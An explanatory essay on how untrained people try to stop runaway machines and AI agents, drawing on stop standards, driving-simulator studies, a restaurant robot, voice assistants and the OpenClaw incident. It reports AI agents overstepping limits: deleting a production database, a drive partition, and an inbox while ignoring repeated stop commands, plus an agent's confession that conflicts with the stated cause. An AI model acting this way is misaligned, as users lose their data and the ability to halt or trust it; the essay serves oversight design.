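# How ordinary people try to stop a misbehaving machine, and how to build a stop that works for them

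## What has to happen between a fault and a halt

A stop command is anything a person says, types or presses to make a machine stop what it is doing. Physical machines have long had dedicated controls for this, such as the cord in a railway carriage or the red button beside an escalator. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces US law on stopping machines back to 1893, when Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed.

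Conversational agents, which are programs that people direct by speech or text, have a newer form of the same problem. Some only talk, while others also act on files, accounts or devices. An action outside the conversation, such as deleting an email or running a command, is a tool call. When an agent misbehaves, the person nearest to it is usually its user, who has no training in stopping it and may have only seconds to act.

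### The chain of steps

Suppose Dana asks the assistant on her phone to tell her sisters that their father's operation went well. The assistant picks the wrong contact group, 200 clients of the firm she works for, and sends one message every two seconds. If nobody stops it, it will finish in under seven minutes. To stop it early and limit the harm, the following has to happen in this order.

1. Dana notices. The assistant shows only "Working on it", so her first sign of trouble is a puzzled reply from a client. If the phone is in her bag, she learns of it when the job is over.
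2. She decides to stop it. The reply might point to a single slip, and her sisters may still be waiting for news. While she weighs this, messages keep leaving.
3. She finds a control. The app has a stop button, but only on the screen where she gave the instruction, and she is now in her inbox.
4. She uses it. She might do something else instead, such as ringing the client to apologise.
5. The machine receives the command. If her train has just entered a tunnel, her tap goes nowhere.
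6. The machine halts. If the sending program checks for commands only after it has finished the list, she has stopped nothing.
7. The machine confirms. Without a sign that sending has ended, Dana taps again, and if the same button also means "resume", her second tap restarts the job.
8. Dana repairs the damage. Sixty clients now know about her father's operation, and halting the assistant does not change that.

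Doing well at seven of these steps does not make up for failing at the other one. The probabilities of success also multiply, so if each of the first six steps went right nine times in ten, independently of the rest, the messages would stop early only about 53 times in a hundred.

Safety engineers have drawn a similar sequence for decades. The International Organization for Standardization's standard on emergency stops (ISO, 1996) includes a timeline that begins when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary. It continues through the pressing of the control, the stop itself and the reset, and ends when the machinery can start again. The timeline has no step for repair, which is reasonable for a lathe but a serious omission for a program that sends messages.

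Reported failures of AI systems fall all along the chain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into twelve kinds of failure, and five of the twelve match steps in Dana's story:

- in 152 incidents nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people;
- in 81 the user had no easy way to pause, redirect or constrain the system;
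- in 60 the fault was visible but left no time to act;
- in 42 an attempt to stop the system, or to hand over to a human, did not restore control;
- in 42 the people affected could not undo the action or get a remedy.

The figures don't show which step fails most often, because one incident can count under several headings and the databases cover only incidents that reached the press. About two thirds of the incidents also involved systems that left the user in charge of each exchange, many of them plain chatbots. In the "no time to act" group, however, 54 of the 60 cases came from agents working largely on their own. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A stop that depends on a person is unlikely to happen that quickly, so protection against such an action has to be in place before the agent starts.

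People may not press a stop button even when it is marked and working. In February 2026 an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, caught a man who had fallen, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using the stop button beside them, until a transit employee halted the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot show that the campaign caused the faster response, since news of the death may have done as much.

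### Stop, pause, cancel, switch off, undo

In everyday speech, "stop" can mean several operations, which differ mainly in what they leave behind. The table shows what each leaves in Dana's case, with 60 messages gone and 140 remaining.

| Operation | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Brings the machine to a safe halt by one human action | Sixty sent messages, and an agent that stays halted until someone resets it |
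| Pause | Halts the work but keeps it, so that the user can resume at no cost | Sixty sent messages, and 140 ready to go |
| Cancel | Ends one task and drops the rest of it | Sixty sent messages, and an agent still free to carry on with other tasks |
| Switching off | Cuts the power or ends the program | Sixty sent messages, whatever other services have already accepted, and perhaps no record of how far the job got |
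| Undo | Reverses the effects of actions already taken | An agent that is still sending, unless someone has also halted it |

The difference between an emergency stop and a pause affects how people behave. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) distinguishes the two by how the system resumes. After an emergency stop, somebody has to go through a restart procedure, which can be awkward. After a lighter intervention, the system stays active in the background, and the same controls set it going again. The paper adds that people tend to let a process run on rather than press the emergency button, because restarting is burdensome. If that holds for agents, people will be late to stop one whose only stop throws away an hour of work.

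Switching software off is often not the most thorough way to stop it. Perez points out that a halted system leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop must close each of these in turn. Machine builders also distinguish stopping from switching off. *Safety of machinery* (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has separate clauses for emergency stop and emergency switching off.

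Undoing what an agent has done is a separate job from stopping it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility broadly, as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. It makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects. Reversal is not always possible. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that set out to clear one project's cache and deleted a whole drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, so an undo button would have had nothing to restore, and attempts at recovery largely failed.

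A user can also take over, halting the agent and then doing the work directly, for instance by taking control of the browser it was using. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) treats interruption and takeover together and raises a question that both leave open: should an interrupted agent abort at once, finish the current step, or roll back what it has just done? Factories have had to answer a similar question for moving machinery.

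### What industry expects of an emergency stop

The electrical standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories, 0, 1 and 2. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop immediately removes power from a robot arm. Every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps its power while it slows down along that path and loses it once it has stopped. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards, so the arm stands still but is ready to move.

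IDEC's *Group Safety Standards IEC60204-1*, a guide from a maker of industrial switches, notes that an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. Category 2 does not qualify; it leaves the machine powered, so one faulty signal could set it moving again. The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment, because an abrupt halt can itself cause harm.

The categories apply fairly well to agents. Killing the program in the middle of an action resembles category 0. It is fast but may leave a file half written. Letting the current step reach a safe end and then withdrawing the agent's access to the user's accounts resembles category 1. Pausing the agent with its access intact resembles category 2. One difference is that an arm stops welding when it loses power, but a request that has already reached a mail server will go through whatever happens to the program that sent it.

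The behaviour of the emergency stop itself is the subject of another standard, ISO 13850, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). Its basic rules are short:

- A single human action starts the stop.
- The stop is available at all times and overrides every other function, without impairing protections such as the release of a trapped person.
- It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. No start command works in the meantime, and the reset must not itself restart the machine.
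- It covers the whole machine. Where that would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, a stop may cover one section, provided that people at the control can tell which.
- It supplements guards and other safety measures and never replaces them.
- A person deciding whether to press it should not have to consider what will happen as a result.

According to IDEC's *ISO13850*, the stop button is red, on a yellow background if there is one, and should carry no text, so that a worker who cannot read the local language does not hesitate. The instructions must also tell people to inspect the machine for the cause before resetting it. If the control panel is detachable, at least one stop device must always be available on the machine itself.

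Regulators read "available at all times" strictly. *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), a European Commission paper, describes the flap stop, a hinged yellow cover with a red button that pushes the machine's ordinary stop contact when someone hits it. The flap stop does not count as an emergency stop because a user can leave the flap open. Dana's button, which is on one screen of one app, would fail for much the same reason.

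ISO 13850 applies to machinery, so it doesn't bind the maker of a chat assistant (the EU's AI Act separately calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure in high-risk AI systems). The standard is still a useful yardstick, and its rule about consequences is probably the hardest for agents to meet. A factory worker can hit the red button without thinking about the product on the line, but Dana has to wonder whether stopping will lose her draft or leave her sisters without their news. While she wonders, another message goes out every two seconds.

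### How an agent runs

A conversational agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. To send an email, for example, the model can only generate a text request, which a second, ordinary program with the necessary passwords and connections carries out.

The model and the agent program work in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes for the company's coding agent. The model receives the user's instruction and either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a call. A complex task can chain dozens of tool calls, according to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, and developers can add code that blocks or changes a call before it runs.

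GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that each pass is one call to the model, which receives the full conversation afresh each time. A message that Dana types while a tool call is running therefore cannot affect the model until a later pass. Her "stop" is then one more line of text beside her original instruction, and it works only if the model responds by requesting no further tool calls. If the assistant sends each of the 200 messages in a separate tool call, her command could take effect in any of the 199 gaps between them, but if it hands all 200 addresses to the mail service in one call, there are no gaps.

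Wang and colleagues describe an agent built on OpenClaw that began deleting the Gmail inbox of a woman who works on AI alignment at Meta. She typed repeated stop commands on her phone, but the agent kept deleting emails. She had to get to her computer to terminate the process, and by then more than 200 emails had been permanently deleted.

What finally worked was a separate stop path, meaning a route from the user to the running program that does not depend on the model reading and obeying a message. Perez explains why such a route can be reliable. The program around the model is conventional software, so revoking its credentials or cutting its connection will stop it, whatever text the model produces. (Messages already waiting in a queue and tool calls already under way need handling of their own.)

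The program may also be running far from the user. It can run on a desktop computer at home or on a company's server, with the model in a data centre somewhere else, and Dana's phone may only show what it is doing. Closing the app then leaves the program running. Pulling the plug helps only if the unplugged machine is the one doing the damage. It worked in Germany when a man's Alexa speaker began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was away. He could not stop it from his phone, and the noise ended when police entered the flat and unplugged the speaker.

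### Why silence is not a halt

The natural way to object to a voice assistant is to talk over it. Designers call this barge-in, and the assistant usually responds by going silent. Silencing an agent that only talks is nearly all a stop needs to do.

When a voice agent can also act, one component turns the model's text into sound and the agent program carries out tool calls separately, so the actions can continue after the speech stops. If Dana shouts "Stop!" while the assistant is saying "I'm letting everyone know that", the voice breaks off. But unless the developer has also connected her interruption to the program that sends the messages, they keep going out, one every two seconds.

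Dana is now worse off than if the voice had kept talking. When a person is told to stop and falls silent, they have normally stopped, so she takes the silence as confirmation and puts the phone away with 140 messages still to go. An agent that works without speaking gives her nothing to interrupt.

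## What people do when a car or robot runs away

Much of the best evidence on what untrained people do when a machine won't stop comes from cars. In unintended acceleration, a car speeds up without the driver meaning it to, for example because a floor mat has trapped the accelerator pedal. Researchers can reproduce this safely in a driving simulator, and regulators collect complaints from drivers who have experienced it on the road.

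### Drivers who knew the answer and didn't use it

The driver of a runaway automatic car can shift into neutral, which disconnects the engine from the wheels, or into a low gear, which slows the car. Some drivers whose cars had run away reported that they could not slow down this way. To find out why, Pollard, Fisher and colleagues put 161 people in a driving simulator and made the car accelerate on its own (*Driver Ability to Cope with Unintended Acceleration by Shifting Gears*, 2017). They compared six types of gear selector. Each participant drove with an unfamiliar one, and nobody told them that shifting would help.

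More than 80% of participants crashed or took over 90 seconds to bring their speed under control, and 40% never tried the gear selector. The researchers then explained how to slow the car and repeated the fault. After this very brief training, more than 75% regained control in about 25 seconds.

First-trial performance is what untrained people do the first time they face a fault without warning. It is the most important result for an emergency control, because most users will face the emergency once or never.

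Failing to think of the gear selector explains only some of the failures. Over 80% of participants failed and 40% never tried the selector, so at least 40%, more than 60 people, tried it and still failed. Perhaps they tried it late or fumbled with an unfamiliar lever. Only one of the six selector types was significantly harder to use than the others, so the lever's shape was probably not the main problem.

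Immediately after the first trial, most participants could remember that they should have shifted down. Pollard and colleagues suggest that acute stress may have kept them from remembering this during the trial. If they are right, people can know what to do and still be unable to recall it in an emergency, and a tip that an assistant shows on the day of installation won't help much by itself. Alternatively, some participants may have worked out the answer only when asked after the drive, when they were no longer dealing with a runaway car and the question hinted that there was something to remember.

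The improvement after training is also hard to attribute to knowledge alone. By the second trial, participants had heard the solution, but they had also experienced the fault once and had good reason to expect it again. A driver who learned the solution a year ago and meets the fault unexpectedly would probably do worse. And 25 seconds is still slow, since Dana's assistant would send another dozen messages in that time.

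### Hesitation on the brake

Few drivers think of the gear selector as a way to stop, but all of them are used to pressing the brake pedal. Gaspar and McGehee (2019), in *Driver brake response to sudden unintended acceleration while parking*, studied how people use the brake. Younger and older drivers completed a drive in a simulator that moves to feel like a real car. As they were parking at the end, the car surged forward as if it had malfunctioned.

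The researchers recorded how each person braked and used statistics to group similar responses. They found three patterns: hard braking, gradual braking with pumping of the pedal, and light braking or none. The patterns diverged about one second after the surge began. Over half of the drivers responded indecisively, in ways that Gaspar and McGehee judge could lead to a crash. Older women braked with less force than younger drivers or men did.

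People don't have to be reminded that a familiar control exists, but they may not use it firmly. A driver who pumps the brake pedal, for example, has found the right control but stops holding the car back between presses.

Software removes some of this problem, since a light tap on a screen works as well as a hard one. But users may well still be indecisive. Typing "wait, are you sure?" to an agent that is deleting files is something like pressing the brake lightly. The one-second figure is less likely to apply to software, because a misdirected email gives the user no physical signal like the push a driver feels when a car surges.

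Gaspar and McGehee, whose study used money from a Toyota legal settlement, say drivers may need assistance systems that help in such emergencies. These systems would rely less on the person, which is also sensible when an agent can wipe a database in nine seconds.

### A button that behaved differently on the road

With an ordinary ignition key, a driver turned off the engine the same way whether the car was parked or moving. With keyless ignition, the driver carries a fob that transmits a code, and usually starts and stops the engine with a push button. Carmakers worried that a driver reaching for another control at speed might bump the button and shut off the engine, losing power assistance for steering and braking. Some therefore designed the button so that a tap stopped the engine when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold it down for as long as three seconds when the car was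 moving.

*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposal by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to standardise these buttons, describes a fatal crash in California. In July 2007 a Toyota Camry accelerated out of control and hit a Honda Accord, killing the Honda's driver. The Camry's driver reported pushing the power button several times, but he did not know that he had to hold it down.

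In August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a loaned Lexus driven by a 19-year veteran of the California Highway Patrol. A floor mat of the wrong type had apparently trapped the accelerator. The investigator also listed the ignition button's three-second delay, which nothing on the dashboard explained, as a significant factor. NHTSA's account doesn't establish that the driver pressed the button, so the Camry case is better evidence of how people use it.

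Drivers who survived similar events wrote to the regulator. One was approaching a toll booth when the car took off. The driver put both feet on the brake and reported that neither the ignition button nor the gear shifter responded. Another had just overtaken a slower car and couldn't get the engine to stop pulling. That driver pressed the brakes several times, pushed the power button, worked the cruise control lever and tried neutral, but nothing worked. Both drivers thought of the gear selector, unlike 40% of the people in Pollard's simulator, but they were presumably driving cars they knew.

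NHTSA concluded from such complaints that drivers will reach for the engine button when a car runs away, and that they expect it to work as it always does. NASA engineers who helped NHTSA investigate runaway Toyotas had already explained why the button failed these drivers. They wrote that in an emergency, people most commonly go back to a procedure they have practised often and that has always worked. Drivers were used to pushing the button briefly, which doesn't turn off the engine while the car is moving, however many times they repeat it.

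The design gave drivers no way to discover their mistake. The button needed a three-second hold, so a quick tap did nothing, and drivers couldn't tell whether the button was broken or needed a longer press. Tapping again was reasonable, but repeated quick taps didn't work either.

Even people whose job was to answer questions about these systems could get them wrong. The Safety Record's *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards* draws on internal documents from a lawsuit against Fiat Chrysler. The company gave owners substantive answers about how the keyless system worked in 17 cases, and 12 of those answers contained incorrect information. Owners who asked how to turn off the car could not count on a correct answer, though the quoted exchanges concern engines left running rather than runaway cars.

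An agent can easily have the same flaw. Suppose Dana taps a button every day to cut short long written answers, but it doesn't stop background jobs, which she can end only from a settings menu. Each use trains her to press the wrong button, so when a background job starts sending 200 messages, she will tap it, and probably tap it again.

### Half a second, parked or moving

In December 2011 NHTSA proposed a single rule for parked and moving cars. The driver would press the button for half a second, and the engine would have to be off within one second of the start of the press. After that, only the driver could restart it, so that fuel-saving systems, which turn the engine off and on at traffic lights, would not undo an emergency stop.

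Half a second was a compromise that NHTSA believed was long enough to prevent most accidental shut-offs and short enough for drivers to tolerate each time they parked. The agency did not require the same press for starting the car, because drivers are impatient to get going and a 60-millisecond tap was enough to start some models.

The figure came from SAE International's *Keyless Ignition Control Design* (2011), a voluntary guideline from an engineers' association, meant to reduce user errors with keyless ignition. For a moving car, the guideline let carmakers choose any press time from half a second to two seconds. NHTSA rejected the range because drivers would still encounter buttons that behaved differently. The guideline also called for the engine to stop after two or three presses in a row. NHTSA left this out. It reasoned that drivers had been tapping repeatedly only because their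 everyday tap didn't work, and that they wouldn't need to repeat the everyday press once it worked on the road.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2012), a campaign group, supported the uniform press but thought this reasoning too optimistic about how drivers behave in a panic. People jab at lift and pedestrian-crossing buttons even when they are only impatient. The group argued that some drivers in a runaway car would do the same, however often they had practised a steady press. It wanted repeated short presses to stop the engine as well. It also asked NHTSA to base the half-second figure on a study of drivers, and suggested a sound to signal that the shutdown was under way.

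Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety seems to have the stronger argument. NHTSA's case depends on drivers making a habit of the half-second press, which would take time for anyone used to a car that responds to a tap. Even practised drivers might press for less time in a panic. Accepting three presses in a row as well as the half-second press would help these drivers and cause few accidental shut-offs, because an elbow or a bracelet rarely hits a button three times in a row. However, no experiment in the exchange shows which side is right.

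Carmakers originally required the long hold to prevent accidental shut-off, which is a real danger on a motorway. NHTSA asked for data comparing this danger with that of being unable to stop, and suggested that better placement of the button could prevent many accidental shut-offs. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety agreed about placement and proposed that NHTSA search its complaints for cases of accidental shut-off. Neither organisation gave a count of such cases. The trade-off is easier for most agents, because an accidental stop that works as a pause delays the user by a few seconds.

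NHTSA also considered what should happen after a driver presses "off". Some cars shifted into neutral and left the engine running, which preserved power assistance for the steering and brakes. Others did not let the driver shut down the engine while the car was moving. A third option was a "limp home" mode, in which the car would keep going at reduced power. NHTSA rejected all three, arguing that a driver who has pressed "off" and finds the engine still running may be confused and do something unwanted. It invited comments on whether losing power assistance was the greater risk.

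An agent's designer faces much the same choice if "stop" means "finish the current batch first". There may be good reasons to finish the batch, but to the person who pressed the button, it will look as though the stop has failed.

### The rule that never arrived

According to The Safety Record, which is sharply critical of both NHTSA and the industry, manufacturers firmly opposed the proposal and accused the regulator of doing too little research to justify it. No final rule followed. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule for keyless cars, but to address a different danger, carbon monoxide poisoning. Drivers were leaving engines running in their garages, believing they had turned them off, and the gas was filling their homes.

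NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024) lists the 2011 proposal as part of the work on this new mandate. As of December 2024, the agency was still researching how long an engine should idle before shutting itself off, and it planned a supplementary proposal for summer 2025. Ten senators complained that nothing had appeared in a letter dated 25 November and released by Senator Markey's office (2025).

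After fourteen years, the half-second press had neither become law nor been formally abandoned. (NHTSA did withdraw a separate proposal from 2012, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*.) It is unclear whether the half-second press will survive in a rule about idling engines, because the status report discusses only automatic shut-off and carbon monoxide. Meanwhile, NHTSA counted about 5,000 vehicles with keyless ignition in the 2002 model year and more than 1.2 million in 2008. By 2019, The Safety Record reports, it was standard on 91% of new vehicles.

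In the carbon monoxide cases, drivers made the same mistake as Dana and assumed that a quiet machine had stopped. The angle of a key shows whether the engine is on, but a push button looks the same either way, and modern engines are quiet. In one complaint that NHTSA quotes, a Lexus owner closed the garage door, went to bed and woke at about 2:15 a.m. to a carbon monoxide alarm, with the engine still running. When Fiat Chrysler surveyed drivers about the problem, one of the three things they most wanted was confidence that the engine was off when they thought they had turned it off.

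### Three people and a dancing robot

In March 2026 news outlets carried a video of a humanoid robot dancing at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes the two-minute video. The robot waves its arms and kicks while guests laugh and film it. It gets too close to a table, and its hands send chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee struggles to pull it away. Two more join in, but the robot keeps marching in place while they hold it. It freezes mid-move when the staff finally deactivate it.

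Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, adds that the three employees had to duck repeatedly to avoid the robot's arms. A restaurant employee said the only consequence was some spilled sauce.

The first employee to grab the robot was also trying to stop it with a device. TechSpot describes her using her phone, apparently to find the controls in the robot's companion app, and Ngo gives a similar account. The Daily Beast says the staff fumbled with a remote control instead. It is unclear from these reports what finally stopped the robot.

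They also don't establish whether the robot had an emergency stop. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* reports a technology analyst at NBC News as saying that the robot must have had a kill switch, although the staff had been unable to use it. The American Bazaar says only that the robot may have one and that the staff might not have known how to use it. Both remarks seem to be based on what such robots usually have. TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn’t go rogue* leaves the question open.

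If the robot had a stop switch on its body, the three people wrestling with it didn't use it in time. If it had no switch, stopping it meant operating a handheld device while holding on to a machine that was swinging its arms. For situations like this, ISO requires a machine with a detachable control panel to always have a stop device on its own body. Someone gripping the robot from behind could have reached a switch on its back.

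The robot may not have malfunctioned. The Daily Beast quotes an employee who said someone had pressed "crazy dance" in a tight space. According to TechCentral.ie, the company said the robot was in a "celebration mode" and a customer had asked for it to come closer. If these accounts are right, the robot was carrying out an ordinary command in the wrong place. A self-check for software faults would not have caught this, so the people in the room had to stop it.

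### People who step back

Grabbing a robot is probably not everyone's first reaction. Restaurant staff are responsible for their guests and know that the machine is something like a toy. In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, Morales, Carter and colleagues watched 64 people who had no such responsibility. Each stood across a table from Baxter, an industrial robot larger than most humans, while it packed groceries and the experimenter stayed behind a curtain.

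The robot packed eight items properly and failed on three. In one failure, it clumsily tried to pick up a cereal box and needed help. In another, it damaged the shopping, either by crushing a bag of crisps or by pushing the whole grocery bag off the table. In the third, which was threatening, it either threw a foam potato over the participant's shoulder or swung a box around close to the participant's body. In response, 53 of the 64 participants visibly moved away.

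Half of the participants saw the cereal box failure before the other failures, and half saw it afterwards. Of those who saw it first, 26 of 32 helped the robot, compared with 19 of 32 who had already watched the robot damage the shopping and threaten them. The difference is only just statistically significant. Helping a robot is also different from stopping one, and Morales and colleagues did not test a stop control.

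Their results still help show where to put a stop button. A button on the robot's body works for someone who is already holding the robot, but people who have stepped back would have to return within reach of its arms to press it. A machine that can frighten people therefore needs a second control at a distance. Morales and colleagues also point out that most people who encounter robots will be bystanders with no access to the controls. The same is true of agents. The clients who received Dana's messages could see that something was wrong before she did, but they had no way to stop it.

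The opposite reaction is just as worrying. Nearly 60% of the people whom the robot had just threatened still reached into its workspace to help. But they may have trusted the laboratory more than the robot. Only 17 of the 64 fully believed the failures were accidental, and one participant mentioned the safety rules that university research must follow.

### From runaway machines to runaway agents

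People in these cases commonly delay, repeat a familiar action, grab the machine, or try to cut its power. Some of these responses carry over to agents better than others.

People might take longer to stop an agent than a car. A runaway car is impossible to miss, so even the slow drivers in the simulators noticed the problem at once. An agent's user may take time to notice one. On the other hand, Dana can read a screen, and she isn't steering through traffic or afraid for her life. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

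Repeating a familiar action will probably carry over best to software agents, because people do it out of habit, even when they are in no physical danger. The woman whose OpenClaw agent was deleting her inbox typed one stop command after another, much as the Camry's driver kept pushing his button. A designer can plan for this by making the most practised gesture stop the machine and ensuring that a second or third press never cancels the first.

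A program has no body to grab, so the nearest equivalents are perhaps closing its window or seizing the mouse. We can't tell from the evidence on cars and robots how often people would try either. It is easier to imagine people trying to cut the power, as drivers did when they pressed the power button and German police did when they unplugged a loudspeaker. But someone whose agent runs in a data centre can only switch off their phone, which may leave the agent working and remove the only screen they could have used to stop it.

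This evidence does not show how common each response would be among an agent's users. Only the two driving simulator studies here give success rates for regaining control or braking, and their participants knew that they were in an experiment and could not be hurt. That may have made them calmer than real drivers, or less determined. Pollard's participants also had an unfamiliar gear selector, which an owner would not.

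The danger in the complaints was real, but NHTSA warns that they are not a random sample, that most had no follow-up investigation and that many incidents may go unreported. A driver who remembers pressing the brake hard may have been pressing the accelerator, and a questionnaire can't detect the mistake. Drivers who stopped the car easily had less reason to complain, and those who died couldn't. The complaints can show that some people tap a button without effect, but not what share of people do. The restaurant video is a single case that spread because people found it funny, and cases where someone quickly switches a robot off don't make the news.

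## What people do when a voice assistant or AI agent goes wrong

Unlike a runaway car, a machine that takes orders in words seems able to understand an objection, so a person who wants it to stop may start by describing the problem. The machine may carry on while they do.

### A complaint, an insult and a command

Recordings from people's homes show what they do when a voice assistant goes wrong. Reeves and Porcheron's *This is not what we wanted* describes a study of five households that each kept an Amazon Echo for a month. The Echo is a speaker with a voice assistant, Alexa, which responds when someone says its name. The researchers collected hundreds of hours of audio, including what people said to one another before and after they spoke to the device, and found more than 180 extended exchanges with Alexa.

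One took place at a New Year's party. Nikos said "Alexa", and after a pause Isabel asked for some New Year's music. Alexa announced an instrumental jazz station and started playing it. Isabel laughed and told Alexa that this was not what they wanted, but the jazz continued. Nikos told Alexa to shut up, which didn't work either. Isabel then told Alexa that Nikos apologised for being so rude. Alexa replied "hi there" and went on playing. Finally Nikos said "Alexa stop stop", and the music stopped.

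Isabel's complaint would have been enough for another person. But as Reeves and Porcheron explain, Alexa handled speech as a series of commands and could barely connect one remark with the one before, so it couldn't act on a complaint that named no action. Isabel couldn't have corrected the underlying mistake either. The device's logs showed that it had transcribed her request wrongly, but it announced the jazz station with no indication of a possible error, so nobody at the party could tell what had gone wrong.

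An agent built on a current language model would very likely interpret Isabel's sentence correctly. That removes only one cause of failure.

The other guests also affected what the two of them said. Isabel's complaint was partly a joke for the room, and her apology was a way of telling Nikos off. Reeves and Porcheron argue that people remain answerable to those around them for what they say to a device. People may therefore soften a command that should be blunt when others are present, although embarrassment probably matters less when the machine is doing real damage. But company also helped, because anyone in the room could have told Alexa to stop, whereas Dana's assistant takes orders only from Dana.

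Reeves and Porcheron chose this exchange as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often complaints fail or how often "stop" works.

### Repeating, rewording and giving up

For *Alexa, You're Really Stupid* (2022), Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues lent Echo speakers to German families who had never owned a voice assistant. They analysed five weeks of logs from nine families (17 adults and 11 children aged 6 to 11). Each family made 519 requests on average.

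When an exchange went wrong, the family usually didn't manage to fix it. For every 100 requests, nearly 11 exchanges ended with the family giving up, and only about two ended in success after someone tried to fix the misunderstanding.

Rewording was by far the most common way people tried to fix a failed request. For every 100 requests that had failed or were meant to fix a failure, the researchers counted about 11 cases of rewording, about two of plain repetition, and between one and two of speaking louder or more distinctly. These cases account for only a small part of such requests, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

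Some people were persistent. One man tried nine times to learn about the World Health Organisation and its member states from Alexa before giving up. He simplified the question, spelled out the abbreviation, got the name wrong, corrected it and tried again. Alexa twice responded to "WHO" with an explanation of add-ons for the Internet Explorer browser, and four times it gave no response.

The families' responses changed little with practice. Both adults and children repeated themselves less in the second part of the study, but the drop was only just statistically significant. Mavrina and colleagues found no clear change in how often people reworded, changed their way of speaking or gave up without trying. Perhaps the families had learned that repetition rarely worked, but the study didn't test this. With only nine families over five weeks, it was also too small to rule out other changes.

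Younger children behaved differently when a machine didn't respond. In *Why Doesn't It Work?*, Cheng, Yen and colleagues gave 14 children aged three to five a tablet game in which they had to say "quack" to a cartoon duck. The researchers' recording software accidentally took over the microphone, so the game could not detect anything the children said. The researchers ended up with 107 recordings of children talking to a game that could not respond to their speech.

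The children repeated the word "quack" in 79% of the recordings, changed their volume in 63% and varied the word or its pronunciation in 34%. They gave up in only 18 recordings and asked a parent to take over in six. They often waited, sometimes as long as ten seconds, before trying again. The game also invited them to speak 91 times across the recordings, and they ignored only two of the invitations.

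Parents usually began by suggesting that the child try again, or quacked at the tablet themselves. Later they admitted they didn't know what was wrong, and some eventually said the game was broken. Only the parents considered a technical cause, such as a switched-off microphone. That step is important for someone trying to stop a machine, because it means accepting that more talking won't help and looking for another way.

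The preschoolers mostly repeated themselves while the German families mostly reworded, possibly because the preschoolers were younger and there are few ways to reword "quack". The preschoolers may also have taken the game's silence to mean that it hadn't heard them, while the families may have taken a wrong answer from Alexa to mean that it had misheard. Mavrina and colleagues suspect that what people try next depends more on the assistant's immediate response than on their own characteristics.

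Neither study was about stopping a machine, which matters most for the figures on giving up. People who give up on a question to Alexa only miss an answer. They would presumably try harder to stop an agent that would otherwise keep emailing their clients. The habit of waiting for a reply is more likely to carry over, because people learn it from conversation. If Dana says "stop" and waits ten seconds for a reply, the agent sends five more messages in that time.

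### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails, is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. She published screenshots of her attempts to stop the agent, so the incident is unusually well documented.

Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini desktop computer and sent it instructions from her phone through WhatsApp. For weeks it had handled a "toy" inbox of unimportant email without trouble. In February 2026 she told it to check her real inbox as well and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

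The real inbox was much larger, which triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent program condenses the earlier part of the conversation. According to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), this step removed her instruction to wait. The model still had the task of clearing the inbox.

Yue could see what was happening because the agent posted each command to the chat as it ran. One command, labelled "Nuclear option", was meant to trash every email older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote, "Do not do that." At 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything. At 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW".

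None of the messages worked. Yue wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the incident by killing all the processes on that computer.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. Landymore, in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes its reply that it did remember, had violated the instruction and would not do so again. This conflicts with Yue's explanation that the instruction had been lost. A language model can generate a plausible confession whether or not it matches the cause, and her question may have reintroduced the instruction. Windows Central adds that the agent recorded a new rule in its memory, to show a plan and get approval before acting, but this rule is only text, as the old instruction was.

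Accounts differ on how much damage the agent did:

- The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) has the agent only attempting to delete emails, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* calls the incident a near-miss.
- Dataconomy gives a figure of over 200 deleted emails, as Wang and colleagues do.
- Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds.
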